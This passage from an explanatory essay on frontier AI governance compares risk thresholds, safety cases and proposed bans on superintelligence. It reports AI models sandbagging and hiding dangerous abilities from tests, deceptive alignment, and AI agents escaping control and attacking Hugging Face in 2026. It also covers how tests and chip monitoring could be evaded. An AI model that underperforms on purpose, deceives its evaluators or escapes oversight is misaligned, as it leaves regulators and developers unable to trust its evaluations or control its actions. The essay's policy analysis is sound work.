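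Someone still has to choose the upper limit, and the British and Swiss figures for accidents that kill 1,000 people differ by a factor of 100,000. A duty to reduce risk makes that choice matter less, because a developer has to keep reducing risk even if the limit is too lenient. But if the limit is far too lenient and the available safeguards are poor, a developer could do everything practicable and still run a risk that most people would refuse.

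### The permission at the bottom

Under the three-region scheme, a regulator also draws a second line and openly approves the risk below it by calling it "broadly acceptable", which the Seoul commitments avoided. Someone who dislikes thresholds because they license danger might find this approval worse than a single line with no stated judgment about the risk below it.

The approval would at least be narrower. In the nuclear case it begins at a hundredth of the level the regulator calls unacceptable, and the public can see who gave it. A regulator would have to set the lower line for the whole industry, as it would the upper one, because small risks from separate developers add up. Developers would also have a reason to aim for the lower line. If the worked example had put that line at 1 in a million, the estimate of the developer that cut its risk estimate a hundredfold would have fallen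 below it, and the developer might have avoided even the £80,000.

The scheme could do without the lower line. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 imposes its general duties "so far as is reasonably practicable", which already excuses a company from spending a lot to remove a very small risk. Without a lower line, the developer with the hundredfold lower estimate would still have to buy any safeguard that cost less than £80,000 a year, or £16,000 with the lower factor. The line mainly saves companies and inspectors from having to examine trivial risks. In frontier AI, a risk may look trivial only because nobody has measured it properly, so that saving probably doesn't justify officially declaring the risk acceptable.

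## Proposals to forbid development until safety is shown

Even a developer with a duty to keep reducing risk can start work on a model and continue until somebody shows that the risk is too high. Some critics think this default is the real fault of thresholds. They would forbid development until the developer has shown that the model is safe, as a drug company must do before it can sell a new medicine.

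Moderate proposals would require an outside body to accept a developer's safety case before the developer trains or releases a model. Others would stop work towards superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) altogether, possibly for decades.

### What a safety case contains

Feakins and colleagues trace the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted the method in 1965. By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing the argument as a diagram.

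They sketch such a diagram for a frontier AI system. The top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two events that could make the claim false. The model might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it might be deceptively aligned, meaning it seems to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. For each event, the developer argues that it has adequate controls during development, at release and afterwards. Evidence such as test results goes at the bottom.

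In a safety case, the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim matters most. Suppose a model fails 50 hacking exercises. The exercises may have been too easy to show much about real attacks, the model may have failed on purpose, or someone may later give it better tools. A safety case has to address each doubt. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example of an AI safety case for going straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks.

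### When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous

Under a capability threshold, a developer can usually go ahead with a model that passes the tests. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new models have some dangerous ability, and a test detects it in 80 of them and never raises a false alarm. The other 20 pass along with the 900 harmless models, so the threshold allows 920 models to go ahead, about 2.2% of which are dangerous (20 ÷ 920).

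If a regulator instead asks the developer to show that the chance of a dangerous ability is below 1%, passing this test is not enough. A second test that also misses a fifth of the dangerous models, but independently, would let only 4 of them through and lower the chance to about 0.4% (4 ÷ 904). But a model that hides an ability in one test will probably hide it in the other. The developer would therefore need some reason to think that the model wasn't hiding anything, and this would be difficult to find for a model like GPT-6 Astra that can underperform on purpose without being caught.

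Nobody knows exactly how many dangerous models a test misses. A threshold lets the developer proceed despite this uncertainty, because its model has passed the test. If the developer has to make a safety case, the same uncertainty leaves its argument incomplete, and it has to delay the model. This difference matters more when the models are less well understood.

In their Berkeley proposal, Raman and colleagues combine this approach, which they call "affirmative safety", with their thresholds. Governments would decide how much of each kind of harm is intolerable, and developers would have to show that their models stay within those limits. Developers would need the thresholds to know what they had to prove. If they had no duty to prove it, regulators would have to find the models that exceeded the limits, perhaps after those models had done harm.

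Raman and colleagues hope that developers would release models in stages, and would compete to write thorough safety cases because business customers want to limit their own liability. They admit that safety cases are hard to write for general-purpose models, since a model's abilities can interact and new ones can emerge in particular settings. Governments would also need enough expertise to judge the safety cases.

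### The dispute over the term

Several AI companies already refer to safety cases in their policies. Khlaaf and West, who also object to companies deciding how much risk the public should bear, argue that the companies have changed what the term means. Traditionally, engineers start from a threshold and write a safety case to show that the system meets it. Google DeepMind's framework instead described "a robustness target set based on a safety case". A developer that starts from the safety case could choose a target its model already meets.

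They also object to claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" when the company gives no probability and doesn't define the term. In their view, AI companies have replaced established methods of finding hazards with "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Fault tree analysis, one of the older methods, works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. A buyer who sees the words "safety case" may wrongly assume that the company has done this kind of analysis.

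Feakins and colleagues share much of this complaint but are more hopeful that AI developers can learn the older methods. They mainly object that AI safety cases usually start too late. Engineers trust an aircraft engine partly because of tests on the finished product and partly because decisions made throughout its design reduce the chance of an accident. An AI developer makes similar decisions when it chooses what to leave out of the training data, or whether to adopt a design whose reasoning people would find harder to read. If it begins the safety case only when the model is ready, it may just collect arguments for a release it already wants, which safety engineers call "paper safety".

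Khlaaf and West want developers to test each system for a particular use, so they would probably reject the improved version too. The example by Feakins and colleagues covers a general-purpose system without specifying a use or a tolerable chance of catastrophe.

Safety cases for training are harder still to make because the model does not exist yet, so the developer has to argue from earlier models and from its ability to contain the new one. OpenAI now writes safety cases for its own frontier training, and an agent has already disproved one of the company's assumptions.

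### Four questions for five companies

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the review, though the three speak only for themselves. They thought a safety framework should try to answer four questions:

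- What is the chance that the company fails to anticipate a dangerous capability?
- What is the chance that it fails to detect one?
- What is the chance that it cannot provide adequate safeguards?
- How much risk remains after all the safeguards?

None of the five policies gave a probability or described a process for producing one. The companies mostly listed the dangers they could foresee and planned for those. Meta considered only catastrophes for which it could identify a causal pathway and simulate the scenario. Anthropic made no commitments about highly persuasive models because it did not yet understand the danger well enough.

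Collman and colleagues think a company should account for risks it doesn't understand or has failed to detect. They would accept a rough guess at the size of those risks, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe from causes nobody has anticipated.

The review also found that Anthropic had standards for deployment and security but none for training, and that Google DeepMind treated AI that speeds up AI research mainly as a misuse risk. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports this part of the review, since nobody was misusing the OpenAI agents involved. Other parts are out of date. The review covered OpenAI's 2023 policy, and xAI now promises in its policy to estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be.

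Collman and colleagues believe that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding. They point out that their four questions don't depend on this forecast. Someone who put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand would still want to know how often a test misses a dangerous ability. Khlaaf and West call existential risk speculative, yet they too want developers to prove that their systems meet a threshold. People who disagree about the risk of extinction can therefore agree that developers should bear the burden of proof.

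The forecast matters more to another of the review's charges, that the gaps are deliberate. Collman and colleagues suspect that companies avoid honest estimates because the figures would make further development look reckless. A company that sincerely expected a low figure would not have that reason, although it might still want to avoid the work or the criticism.

### The threshold comes back

A regulator can't judge a safety case without deciding how much risk is acceptable, so the proposal also needs a threshold. Collman and colleagues themselves ask companies to state how much residual risk they would accept. A regulator that approves a safety case also permits development much more explicitly than anything in the Seoul commitments does. Critics who reject thresholds for allowing some risk should therefore reject safety cases too.

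The change is an improvement for critics who mainly object to companies approving their own risks. A regulator would grant permission for a particular system based on particular evidence, and could withdraw it if the evidence changed. The standard could also combine a maximum risk with the ALARP duty to reduce risk further.

The choice of standard can matter as much as the burden of proof. Collman and colleagues would halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. A developer that expected its AI to cure most diseases could meet that standard even if it estimated a fairly high chance of catastrophe. They would probably dispute such an estimate, but their rule is more lenient than the rest of their review suggests.

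### Stopping work on superintelligence

MIRI's research scientists believe that developing smarter-than-human AI this decade would bring "an unprecedented catastrophe", according to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024). Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares, MIRI's president, thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

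If they are right, nobody could honestly write a safety case for superintelligence, and a strict rule requiring one would amount to a ban. MIRI's technical governance team wants an explicit ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that regulators don't know how to align advanced AI with human values either. A regulator could therefore mistakenly approve a bad safety case, and humanity might not get a chance to correct the mistake. Their proposal goes well beyond Hubinger's conditional pauses, which companies would have adopted in their own policies.

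Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, because society already takes strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents put the chance below 10%, but even 1% would be far above the risk regulators allow for a nuclear plant.

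MIRI's draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would forbid training a model with more than 10^24 operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also gives a limit of 10^23 for post-training, the further training of an existing model. The 10^24 limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 exceeded it about fourfold. People could keep using existing models.

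So the ban also relies on a threshold, and anyone could train a model using fewer than 10^22 operations without approval. Scher and colleagues recognise that better algorithms would make models below the limit steadily more capable, so they would restrict research into such algorithms and let a technical body change the limits.

Some politicians want to start with national laws. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and the UK. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the American bill would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. In *Time*, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to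 act without "waiting for another warning shot".

The bill's definition of superintelligence includes AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This is a fair criticism of the wording. Scher and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, but nobody could safely wait to see whether a model met that definition. A limit on computing power avoids the problem because inspectors can apply it before training starts, although it would also stop many harmless models.

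### Rivals and inspectors

Halting a single project is technically easy. Raman and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which almost 97% of experts thought crossing a threshold could trigger an immediate halt. Making rivals stop at the same time is much harder. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the rules elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

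They would enforce the agreement mainly through computer chips, which are easier to track than software. MIRI points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that TSMC makes them on machines available only from ASML. Countries would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running at half speed would take about four years to reach the forbidden 10^24 operations. Cheating faster would require combining many hidden clusters, and the agreement would restrict research into how to do that.

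The draft still has weak points. Its governing council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and it would have to approve short-notice inspections unanimously. Either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, though the other's intelligence agencies could continue to watch it. Either could also withdraw with 12 months' notice. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to distinguish dangerous AI work from harmless work.

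Some countries might also refuse to join. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter a secret project even if some countries stayed out. As a last resort, the draft allows cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. This threat might deter cheating, but a mistaken accusation could start a war.

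The political will for such an agreement did not exist in 2025, as Scher and colleagues (2026) again conceded when their paper appeared in conference proceedings in July. They also repeated that delay could make the plan less effective as AI advances. MIRI answers that political will can appear suddenly after a crisis, and proposes starting with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In September, world leaders at the UN called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, welcomed these calls but said that the situation needed practical solutions.

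### The price of waiting

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities and America's technological lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It could also open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the current AI race opens more. They would still allow narrow systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis.

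Whether a ban would do more good than harm depends heavily on the forecast. Suppose advanced AI would save 5 million lives a year and a ban delayed it by 20 years, so that 100 million people died who would otherwise have been saved. With about 8 billion people alive, the ban would save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points (100 million ÷ 8 billion). If the chance was 10% and the delay halved it, the ban would save 400 million lives in expectation, four times the number lost. If the chance was only 1%, even eliminating it would save only 80 million. Counting future generations would make the case for a ban much stronger. But the delay would help only if researchers used it to learn how to build superintelligence safely, and nobody knows how long that would take.

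Scher and colleagues add that a halt would reduce other dangers, such as mass unemployment and misuse, so people who doubt the extinction forecast might support it too. This is a weaker argument for a ban, since governments have milder ways to deal with those dangers. Scher and colleagues concede that bans are not usually the best response to a dangerous technology.

The forecast remains in dispute. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) regarded the argument of Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky as unsettled. The company Mechanize attacked their book as unfalsifiable in an essay that a LessWrong user reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*. In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Gunitsky (2026) warned that percentages for extinction are only personal degrees of confidence, because there are no past cases to calculate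 odds from.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, point to the escapes and attacks by AI agents that year. These incidents are good evidence that companies can lose control of their current agents, but much weaker evidence that superintelligence would kill everyone.

Testing the claim that superintelligence would be safe requires building it. If developers have to prove safety, this uncertainty is a reason to wait. Opponents of a ban can reply that its supporters should have to prove their case too, since they want to forbid a whole line of research under threat of prison. This reply is much weaker against a rule that requires developers to make a safety case for each model. If a regulator wrongly holds back one model, the developer can return with better evidence and the public loses some months of its benefits, whereas a mistaken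 ban could mean losing decades of benefits.
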